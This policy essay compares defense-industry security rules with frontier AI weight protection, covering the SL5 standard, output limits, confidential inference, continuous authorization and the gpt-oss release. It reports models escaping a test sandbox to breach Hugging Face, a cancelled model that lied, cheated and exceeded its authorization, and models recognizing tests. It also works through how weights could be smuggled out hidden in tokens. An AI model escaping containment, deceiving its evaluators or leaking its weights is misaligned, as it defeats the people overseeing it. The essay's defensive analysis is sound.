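*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still listed the standard as version 0.1 after an update on June 4. Work on it has continued. The program NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the task force on AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers. It also lists a RAND talk on a standard for SL3 and one on a data center security framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

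OpenAI's accident in July 2026 shows why the task force insists on a complete air gap. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it called a highly isolated environment. The one exception to the isolation was that the models could install software through an internal server that fetched packages from outside. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An interface for customers would be a much larger exception than this ordinary one.

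### Whether customers matter less

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its own AI research. At that stage, the task force argues, customers will become less important, because a model will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company sells. The standard therefore specifies that the SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible components, and it includes no procedure for serving anyone outside.

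Part of this argument is sound. A model that can improve its successors would be worth stealing even if it had no customers, and a company needs only a few sites to use it for research. The standard also covers only models above a capability threshold that the company sets, so a company could seal its strongest model and keep selling weaker ones from ordinary data centers.

But research of the kind the task force describes needs huge amounts of computing power, and the money for it still comes from customers. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose sales to competitors that sold theirs. Investors might cover the difference for a while, as they have covered AI companies' losses before, but they would be betting on research results instead of sales.

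Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model, is a harder test of the argument. If Anthropic had designated that model for SL5 protection, it could not have sold either version as it did, because both served outside customers. If it had not designated the model, the standard would not have protected a model that worried the US government enough to impose export controls. Because the company chooses its own threshold for designation, it can always avoid this conflict by setting the threshold above whatever it wants to sell.

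A company might keep a new model in a sealed data center for several months and then release it. This would protect the company's lead during that period, which may be when the model is most valuable to a rival. On release, copies would go to data centers around the world. Government agencies have procedures for deciding when a secret no longer needs protection, and the standard would need similar procedures for models.

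The companies SL5 was designed for may also need it before they can use it. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The institute hosts the task force and is making a case for its work.

### Letting customers into the network

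The company could open a narrow, guarded connection for customers, but the traffic would be hard to check automatically. The Pentagon's systems for passing information between classified and unclassified networks work best with predictable material, such as a position report in a fixed format, which a machine can check against strict rules. Customers send an AI model anything from a poem to a million lines of code, and the answers are equally varied.

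Incoming questions would cause as much trouble as outgoing answers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the company to hold all outside data, explicitly including prompts, in a separate area until it has screened the data for attacks on the model. When the automatic screen flags something, a person may have to review it. Researchers can tolerate that delay for a batch of training data, but a customer asking about a spreadsheet expects an answer in seconds. The task force also concedes that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers.

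Anthropic already serves some customers on isolated networks by running its government version of Claude on classified ones. The users work at secure computers inside the same network, so no question or answer has to cross to the internet. This suits an intelligence agency that already has secure rooms and cleared staff. A bank that wanted the same arrangement would have to build a Red Zone and send its programmers to work there without their phones. A few dozen companies with an urgent need might accept that, but few of Anthropic's thousands of large customers would.

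Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, proposes a government version of this approach in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He wants the Defense or Energy Department to begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. The sites would handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, could house a model that turned out after training to need more protection. Full-size centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

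So Nevo starts with running models, while the task force starts with research. His order makes sense for the government, which needs somewhere to use a dangerous model safely and can require its staff to come to the network. A 2026 report from the think tank IFP recommends a similar but smaller step, in which the government would prototype guidelines against weight theft in its own facility. None of these plans would let the general public use a model at SL5.

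RAND similarly wrote in 2024 that companies would need further research before they could run commercial models at SL5. It recommended a new kind of device modeled on hardware security modules, which banks use to hold encryption keys. Other computers can use such a module to sign or decrypt data, but they can't extract the key. An equivalent for AI would return the model's answers without releasing the weights.

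### How long a terabyte takes to leak

If a company does serve customers from a protected site, a limit on outgoing data is the most promising defense. A simple calculation shows how strong this defense is and why it weakens as the business grows.

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Models produce text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and 17 bits can identify any of about 131,000 tokens. A site that sends out a million tokens a second therefore needs a connection of only 17 megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections. Suppose also that a thief has taken over the site's software and can replace everything it sends with pieces of the weights without anyone noticing.

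| Tokens the site may send each second | Outgoing data | Time to send the whole file | Time if the thief can hide only one bit in each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 17 megabits a second | About 6 days | About 97 days |
| 10,000 | 0.17 megabits a second | About 570 days | About 27 years |

The six-day figure assumes that customers receive nothing but stolen data, but they would complain within minutes. To avoid being noticed, a thief would have to hide the data in answers that still read normally, perhaps by choosing between two equally good words. The last column assumes that each token can hide one bit this way. That rate is a guess, because the real one depends on the text and on how closely anyone checks it.

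Other assumptions make theft look slower than it could be. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, which would halve all the theft times in the table. The labels and formatting that software often adds to each piece of text it sends over the internet matter even more. If they take up 200 bytes per token, a site that sends a million tokens a second needs a connection of 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who filled that connection could take the weights in about an hour and a half. The limit must therefore apply to bare tokens as they leave the enclave, and computers outside should add the labels and formatting.

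A cap of 10,000 tokens a second protects well against theft, because a thief would need 570 days to extract the model. Leading companies replace their models within months, so the stolen model would be obsolete by then, though it might still be useful for designing a weapon. But the cap also means that the site can serve only 200 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second.

A company could serve more customers by building more sites. A hundred sites with this limit could together send a million tokens a second, but a thief who controlled all of them could take one percent of the model file from each and have the whole model in six days. Controlling a hundred sites is harder than controlling one, unless they all run the same software and trust the same source of updates, in which case one malicious update could reach every site. Each additional site also gives thieves another building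 to break into and another set of employees to bribe.

A company therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as for each site, but demand is too high for a low fleet limit. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 100 million a second. That number probably includes customers' questions, which are often much longer than the answers. If a tenth of the tokens were answers, OpenAI was sending out 10 million a second, enough to carry out the example model's weights in about 14 hours. Sending that many under the lower cap would have required a thousand sites.

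The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* states that its limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. This assumption can hold for a single small commercial site, and for a research site, especially with the methods the task force suggests, such as deleting the model's long reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It does not hold for a worldwide service as a whole.

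Companies can still make theft from a fleet of data centers slow and easy to notice. Those that charge by the token already count what they send to each customer, so they can compare the data leaving a site with the answers customers paid for and investigate any excess. They can also use separate administrators and update systems for different groups of sites, so that one break-in doesn't give access to all of them. Neither measure would detect data hidden inside genuine answers, but a thief who hid data this way would also have to collect those answers from customers' accounts.

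### Weights that nobody can read

Limits on outgoing data assume that a thief has reached readable weights. Confidential inference tries to prevent that, even in a data center that belongs to somebody else. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Confidential inference confines the decrypted weights to protected hardware, in roughly these steps:

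1. The developer sends the data center encrypted weights and keeps the key.
2. The server sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and records a digital fingerprint of the software running there.
3. The server's chip signs this record with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's computers check the signature and the fingerprint, and send the key only if the software is a version the developer approved.
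5. The protected area decrypts the weights and answers requests. The data center's administrators see only encrypted data.

The same method can keep customers' questions private, and a paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) covers both uses. Most existing protected areas are in ordinary processors, while models run on specialized AI chips. The paper describes extending the protection to these chips either by building it into them or by connecting them securely to a protected area in the ordinary processor. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* already lists protected enclaves among the basic measures for AI systems in general.

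Current hardware is not good enough for SL5, though. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so someone who defeats the processor's protection can also get past the chip's protection. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the attestation secrets of Intel processors, as well as signing keys that software was using inside an AMD processor's protected area. With Intel's attestation secrets, a thief can make an unprotected machine pass the developer's check and receive the key to the weights.

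Developers most need confidential inference in rented data centers, where they can't choose the employees or inspect the building. But a foreign intelligence service that can get an employee into one can also carry out this kind of physical attack. Until the hardware improves, confidential inference protects best against curious administrators and remote hackers.

Approved software can also leak the weights. One approved routine might copy data between areas of memory, and another might send answers to customers. Each is harmless alone, but a thief who controls the order in which they run could use them to send out pieces of the weights. The task force suggests making the chip verify the whole sequence of operations, or combining the operations into larger units that the developer has checked as a whole. Both defenses are at an early stage, and adding security features to a new chip takes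 years.

The defense industry has experience with this problem. Nevo wants the government to help chipmakers adopt its anti-tamper and emission-control technology, though he acknowledges that the United States has withheld some of it as sensitive. Sharing more of this technology would help AI companies that serve customers more than SCIF rules would, because it protects model weights that have already left the company's own facilities.

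### Where the companies stand

AI companies have begun to use some of these defenses. In May 2025, Anthropic said its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 included preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. The company's security systems can block suspicious traffic, and Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also said the work had forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic has not published the limits, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real numbers. The protections were not designed to stop state programs that specifically target the company.

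In 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and this is still one of the few public assessments of their security. Nevo criticized both the companies' practices and their plans. He wrote that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google has since revised its framework, so this criticism applies to what the companies promised in early 2025. Outsiders can't say with confidence how much progress the companies have made on security.

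No frontier AI company had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights by December 2025, and none appears to have done so since. The security failures that have become public involved other things:

- In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of its technology. Training data and algorithms are not thought to have leaked, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).
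- In April 2026, a group gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. According to a Bloomberg report cited in TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), its members guessed the model's online location with information from a breach at Mercor, a training-data company, and one of them had access through contract work. They could use the model, but they did not take the weights.

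Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concluded from the Mythos case that Anthropic's security was not good enough for dangerous models. The case is strong evidence of poor control over who could use the model, but weaker evidence about how well Anthropic guarded the model's weights. An air gap would have stopped the group, because there would have been no online location to guess, but it would also have kept out most of the companies Anthropic had invited to test the model.

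Less valuable weights have leaked, and in both of the best-known cases the leak came from a copy the developer had given to someone else, not from a break-in. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. These are small precedents, but they support the concern about copies more directly than any theory about state hackers.

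The lack of confirmed thefts from frontier companies is weak evidence that none has happened. A government that stole a leading model would have good reason to use it quietly, and the company might not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Su Bin's partners began their campaign against defense contractors in 2008, and the public learned of it in 2014. A victim may also have little legal duty to report a theft. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Defense contractors, by contrast, must report any break-in that affects their protected data.

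## GPT-6 Astra and security approval for products that change within months

The buildings and chips that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for take years to prepare, but the models inside them go out of date within months. Defense officials expect to examine a system before anyone uses it, and weapons change slowly enough to allow that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have left them little time. The company warned on August 7, 2026 that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, began releasing it on September 3, and released its successor on November 17.

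### Twelve years and seven weeks

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its 2026 assessment covered 104 programs and found that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability (Army Times, 2026, though the headline wrongly presents the 12 years as a delay). Even the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and urgent equipment allows five years.

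The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI models' ability. The top model on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, nearly 90 models would take the lead in the time an average weapons program needs to deliver.

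The two figures measure different things, since a model stays on sale after another model surpasses it. Updates are a fairer comparison. The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s from July 2023 to July 2024 because the software for a planned upgrade wasn't ready, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks. A fault in flight software can kill a pilot, which justifies some of the difference.

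### Astra's first three months

OpenAI rates its models under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for model weights. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

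OpenAI was already tightening security after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this meant stopping reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and feedback, for two weeks on the models the company planned to release, and holding back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. On August 18, many jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to environments that met the new standard.

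OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). During a test on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

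OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 27 days after the warning. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The product kept changing after that. On September 22, OpenAI described two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to Astra's system card, which is a developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards. A week later it added another appendix for "dots," agents that run on Astra around the clock, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026).

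OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI held it back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

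GPT-6.2 Astra, the version that did come out, is considerably better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In an OpenAI test on recent Chrome and V8 flaws, it ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for the earlier model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). An official who had approved the September model would have known little about the November model's risks.

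OpenAI accepted these delays though no contract required them, and it gave up a release during an intense race with Anthropic. This is decent evidence that a fast-moving company can stop for security. But OpenAI set the requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

### Selling a restricted version

OpenAI could release Astra so soon partly because it did not give every customer the same abilities. Tiered access, which offers a model with different safeguards to different classes of vetted customers, is the closest commercial counterpart to an export version of a weapon. OpenAI runs the tiers through its Daybreak program, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes them as of November.

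| Customers | What OpenAI offered for security work in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paying users in general | GPT-6.2 Astra, with strict limits on help with hacking |
| Daybreak Blue, for approved defenders | Fewer restrictions on defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analyzing malware; early testing of Astra for some members |
| Daybreak Red, for approved testers who simulate attacks | GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit flaws |
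| A small group within Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber, its more capable successor |

To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must prove its identity and eligibility, accept limits on how it uses the model and who it gives access to, and connect only from internet addresses it has registered. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) lists these conditions and reports a test on a set of known flaws in common business software. GPT-6 Astra with its protective filters refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent.

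Anthropic similarly offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations. These are the successors of the two models in the June export order. Google also gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cyber restrictions.

The public version of Astra still has most of the capability that OpenAI restricts, unlike a tank built for export. When OpenAI tested the models on websites without showing them the code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 percent of the flaws and ordinary GPT-6 Astra found 32 percent. The special training therefore explains only part of the difference between the tiers. The rest depends on refusals and filters, which people can get around.

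Both parts of tiered access have failed at Anthropic. The vetting of users failed with Mythos in April, and the filters failed with Fable 5 in June. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests that testers had worded to get around its safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's training, leaving separate filters to catch them.

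A newer version can also be weaker on this point. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, those two models resisted such requests less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI changed what they refuse before releasing them. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter limits make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Most of that loss will fall on hospitals and small software makers that need the help but have not applied for vetting.

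Approved customers can also pass a model's abilities on to their own clients. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its Daybreak models into the security products and services they provide. OpenAI depends on CrowdStrike to control what CrowdStrike's clients can do with the models, though it can cut off CrowdStrike's access much faster than the Pentagon could recover an exported aircraft.

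### How an official authorizes a computer system

Before a federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official has to sign an authorization to operate and take responsibility for the risks that remain. NIST's Risk Management Framework sets out the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The system's owner rates how much harm a breach would cause.
2. The owner selects security controls to match, usually from NIST SP 800-53, then installs and documents them.
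3. An assessor tests whether the controls work and lists the weaknesses.
4. The official reads the results and either authorizes the system, often for up to three years, or refuses.
5. The owner monitors the system and reports significant changes, which can send it back through earlier steps.

DCSA decides whether to approve a contractor's classified computers, and the process often takes many months. If an official had begun a six-month review of Astra on August 7, the approval would have arrived in February 2027, when GPT-6.2 Astra would already have been waiting for its own review. OpenAI released at least seven models between September 3 and November 17, so if each version had needed separate approval, the queue would have kept growing.

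The government does not usually reapprove a system each time its contents change. When Boeing saves a new manual on an authorized server, for example, the server does not need a new authorization. If the only danger is theft, a new set of weights is much like a new manual. It is stored on the same machines with the same protections, so one approval of the facility can cover many models.

That reasoning fails when the model itself threatens the facility, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. A stronger model might escape from an environment that contained its predecessor, so installing it can be a significant change even if the company replaces no equipment.

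### Approving the pipeline

The Pentagon has had the same problem with its own software. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that writes software for planning air operations, began working under a continuous authorization in 2018. Under it, an official approves the team's computers, its tools and its way of building software. A new version that passes automated security tests can then go into use without another approval. The official monitors live data from the system and can withdraw the authorization.

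In February 2022, the Pentagon's chief information security officer opened this route to other teams that could show constant monitoring of their security controls, active defense against attackers, and a secure process for building software. In September 2025, the department announced a new framework for all its systems, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Officials said the old process relied too much on static checklists, and the new one centers on automation and continuous monitoring. An AI company that asked for approval of its pipeline would therefore be asking for an approach the Pentagon already wants for its own systems.

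OpenAI used a private version of the same idea in August. It set requirements for the environments where its models train and work, rather than approving or rejecting Astra as a whole, and let each job resume once it had moved to an environment that qualified. It also introduced continuous monitoring, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

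OpenAI also approves some customers this way. According to its developer page *Daybreak Red*, approved customers get access to an alias, a name that always points to the latest suitable model, so OpenAI can change the model without customers having to apply again. It made an exception for GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected Red customers could use at first. The exception makes sense because approval for one level of capability shouldn't automatically extend to a much higher one.

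A government scheme could combine the two approaches. Outside inspectors would approve a company's data centers, the systems that store and move weights, and the tests that assign each model to a security tier. A new model could then enter any environment approved for its tier, and would need a full review only if it crossed a new danger threshold. By OpenAI's own ratings, two of its seven autumn models would have needed full reviews. GPT-6 Astra was the first to be rated Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first OpenAI released with a High rating for helping to improve AI systems.

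OpenAI has no such outside inspector with the power to refuse approval. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. This creates the same conflict of interest as when a company accredits its own secure rooms. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and safety organizations would test Astra, but testers who can't stop a release have much less power than an authorizing official.

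Continuous authorization also depends on reliable automated tests. A scanner can check ordinary software for known flaws, but OpenAI has to test whether a model will stay within its instructions, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass through an approved pipeline automatically, so approving the pipeline works better against theft than against misbehavior. Pipeline approval would probably have covered everything important about how OpenAI stored GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, but someone still had to examine that model's behavior before deciding not to release it.

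### How fast a stolen model loses value

Frequent releases leave less time for security work. Gekker and colleagues estimated that a company needs two to three years to reach SL4. If OpenAI kept replacing its flagship every eleven weeks, it would do so nine to fourteen times in that period, while engineers were still rebuilding the defenses. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI didn't monitor all its training runs that used tools. The company hasn't said that haste was the reason, but it later described "great cost and delays," and it might have put the work off to avoid them. Congress has also told the Pentagon to consider how much new security requirements would slow AI development.

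The advantage of changing products quickly is that stolen information goes out of date sooner. In 2010, Su Bin's partners took manuals for the C-17, an aircraft that first flew in 1991 and is still in service, so the information could stay useful for decades. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A company that stole a leading model on its release day would have about four months before its competitors could download something similar for free.

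The relevant gap may be longer for a Chinese thief. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Distillation may account for some of their progress. If so, better defenses against it would widen the gap and keep a stolen model valuable for longer.

These lags measure how long a stolen model would keep whoever has it ahead of others, but some harms don't depend on being ahead. A model that can help a terrorist make a pathogen will still be able to in ten years. In cybersecurity, a few weeks with a stolen model might be enough to do harm. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A spy agency with the stolen weights could build a similar collection and keep using it until someone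 fixed the flaws, long after better models had appeared. It could also use the stolen weights to help develop its own next model.

Rapid replacement is a reason to spend less on protecting an old model whose abilities are freely available elsewhere, but a poor reason to cut spending on the newest one.

### Models that nobody can buy yet

The most valuable model to steal may be an unreleased one. Epoch AI's comparison starts when a model comes out, so a thief who took the model three months earlier would gain those months as well. With a four-month lag for open-weight models, the thief's advantage would last about seven months. The thief might also get a version without the safeguards the developer adds before public release.

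Astra was such a model on August 7, when OpenAI announced stronger encryption and weight protection. These measures applied almost four weeks before any customer could use Astra. The Preparedness Framework requires protection for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but unless the company has deleted the weights, they are still worth protecting, and the tendency to exceed its authority that made the model unfit for customers might not bother an intelligence agency.

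Defense security methods fit a model best before launch, when no customers are using it and the company can keep the weights in a few places. A review of several weeks at that stage is much less disruptive than an interruption to service after launch, although a competitor may use the time to catch up.

A defense contractor can keep a secret prototype in a locked hangar, but OpenAI uses its new models for its own programming and research before it sells them. Before it expanded employees' use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, the company tested the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its research systems and set up Control Room, a central system that can stop the model's tasks. These measures mainly guard against the model's actions. A spy on the staff could use the model for ordinary work without triggering them, so the company also has to control which employees can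 reach the weights.

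## The gpt-oss release and the habit of open publication

OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights weeks before the model went on sale. A year earlier, it had published the weights of its two gpt-oss models for anyone to download. Defense contractors need permission even to give a conference talk about the unclassified parts of a contract. AI researchers come from a field that normally publishes its findings, and their employers have been moving away from that habit unevenly since about 2023.

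### What contractors may publish

Contractors don't publish classified work. The form that comes with each classified contract names the office that must approve any public statement about it. For unclassified work, the main rule is DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), which forbids a contractor to release any information about the contract or a related program without written approval from the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. The contractor must ask at least 10 business days before the release and state what it wants to release, in what medium and why. Subcontractors send their requests through the prime contractor.

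About 280 respondents submit roughly 415 such requests a year, each taking about three hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026), a summary of a government notice. That is about eight requests a week for the whole defense industry, so an official can read each one properly.

The clause exempts fundamental research and information that is already public. The research exemption comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Its policy is to leave the results unrestricted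 as far as possible and to classify the work if national security requires control.

Under the DFARS clause, a contracting officer must determine in writing that a project is fundamental research, and the project can't involve any sensitive unclassified data that DFARS 252.204-7012 protects. A university that studies heat-resistant ceramics for the Pentagon can therefore publish its results, but Lockheed's engineers need permission to describe how they fitted the ceramic to an F-35.

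Export law has similar exceptions. Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts technology once the public can get it and share it without restrictions, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. Section 734.8 exempts the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish, if they have not accepted limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. An AI company that lets managers hold back papers for commercial reasons could lose the Section 734.8 exemption for those papers until they are published.

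These rules can make it legally easier to publish a technology than to sell it to one customer. While model weights were on the Commerce Department's control list, the entry did not cover published weights, so a developer might have needed a license to send an advanced model to one foreign company but not to post it online. ITAR is stricter, because the State Department's position is that a contractor needs approval before it makes technical data public. Lockheed therefore can't remove an F-35 drawing from export control by posting it.

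### What OpenAI gave away and what it kept

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claims that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on core reasoning tests and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

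Most of what is known about how OpenAI built them comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| | What OpenAI published | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The weights, the architecture, and software for running them | The versions it had trained for misuse |
| Training data | The general subjects, a rough size ("trillions of tokens") and a cutoff of June 2024 | The data and a list of its sources |
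| Training method | An outline, and the computing time: 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model | The details of the reinforcement learning |
| Misuse tests | The results and a general description | The full procedure and some of the biology data |

OpenAI also declined to say how many languages the models cover, according to VentureBeat, although the model card gives test results for 14.

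OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, with a separate usage policy. The license allows anyone to change the models, build them into products and distill them into other reasoning models, as Interconnects' *gpt-oss* points out. OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of its paid models partly to prevent distillation, but gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full.

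OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States." OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) argues that the country with the most widely used models shapes the standards that others follow, and it calls AI models "a form of soft power." It also says open models are useful to governments and institutions whose data can't leave the country or go to an outside cloud provider. OpenAI probably had a commercial motive as well, because developers who wanted free models were already using Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's R1.

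### Training a model for misuse

Developers had usually judged the risk of an open-weight model by how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can retrain. Their team at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with machine learning skills, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

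The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused, and found that its general abilities survived. It then made two specialized versions:

- For biology, it trained the model to research questions on the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had planted errors for it to find.
- For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

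The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 model on one of the team's four tests and lower on the others. The cybersecurity version finished three percentage points behind o3 on the professional-level hacking challenges. No model OpenAI tested could complete any of its five simulated network attacks without being given part of the solution. OpenAI had already rated o3 below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold too. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models.

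This was a more demanding test than counting refusals, and OpenAI used its own best training methods for it. But the test only measured what an attacker could do with 2025 methods, and people who downloaded gpt-oss can retrain it with whatever methods researchers invent later. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

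OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models already available to download. During the testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and both did about as well in biology as OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss. Their arrival made OpenAI's release look safer, although gpt-oss had not changed. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the total danger can grow substantially without any company being responsible for much of it. A fixed limit such as the High threshold avoids this problem as long as the company doesn't move it.

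Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as most urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the most urgent, and published its reasons for turning down the other three urgent ones. That is unusually open, but the reviewers could only advise OpenAI, while a contracting officer can refuse a contractor's request.

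### Why nobody can recall the weights

OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can't add safeguards or "revoke access" after release. The larger model is about 65 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to download at one gigabit a second. Anyone who downloads it has a complete copy, which they can run offline and copy again. If Hugging Face, which hosts the official download, deleted its copy, the others would remain. The Apache license is also irrevocable, so OpenAI can't withdraw permission from anyone who follows the terms.

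Security measures added after the release can't protect gpt-oss either. Air gaps, limits on outgoing data and vetted guards keep a model's files from being stolen, but anyone can already download these.

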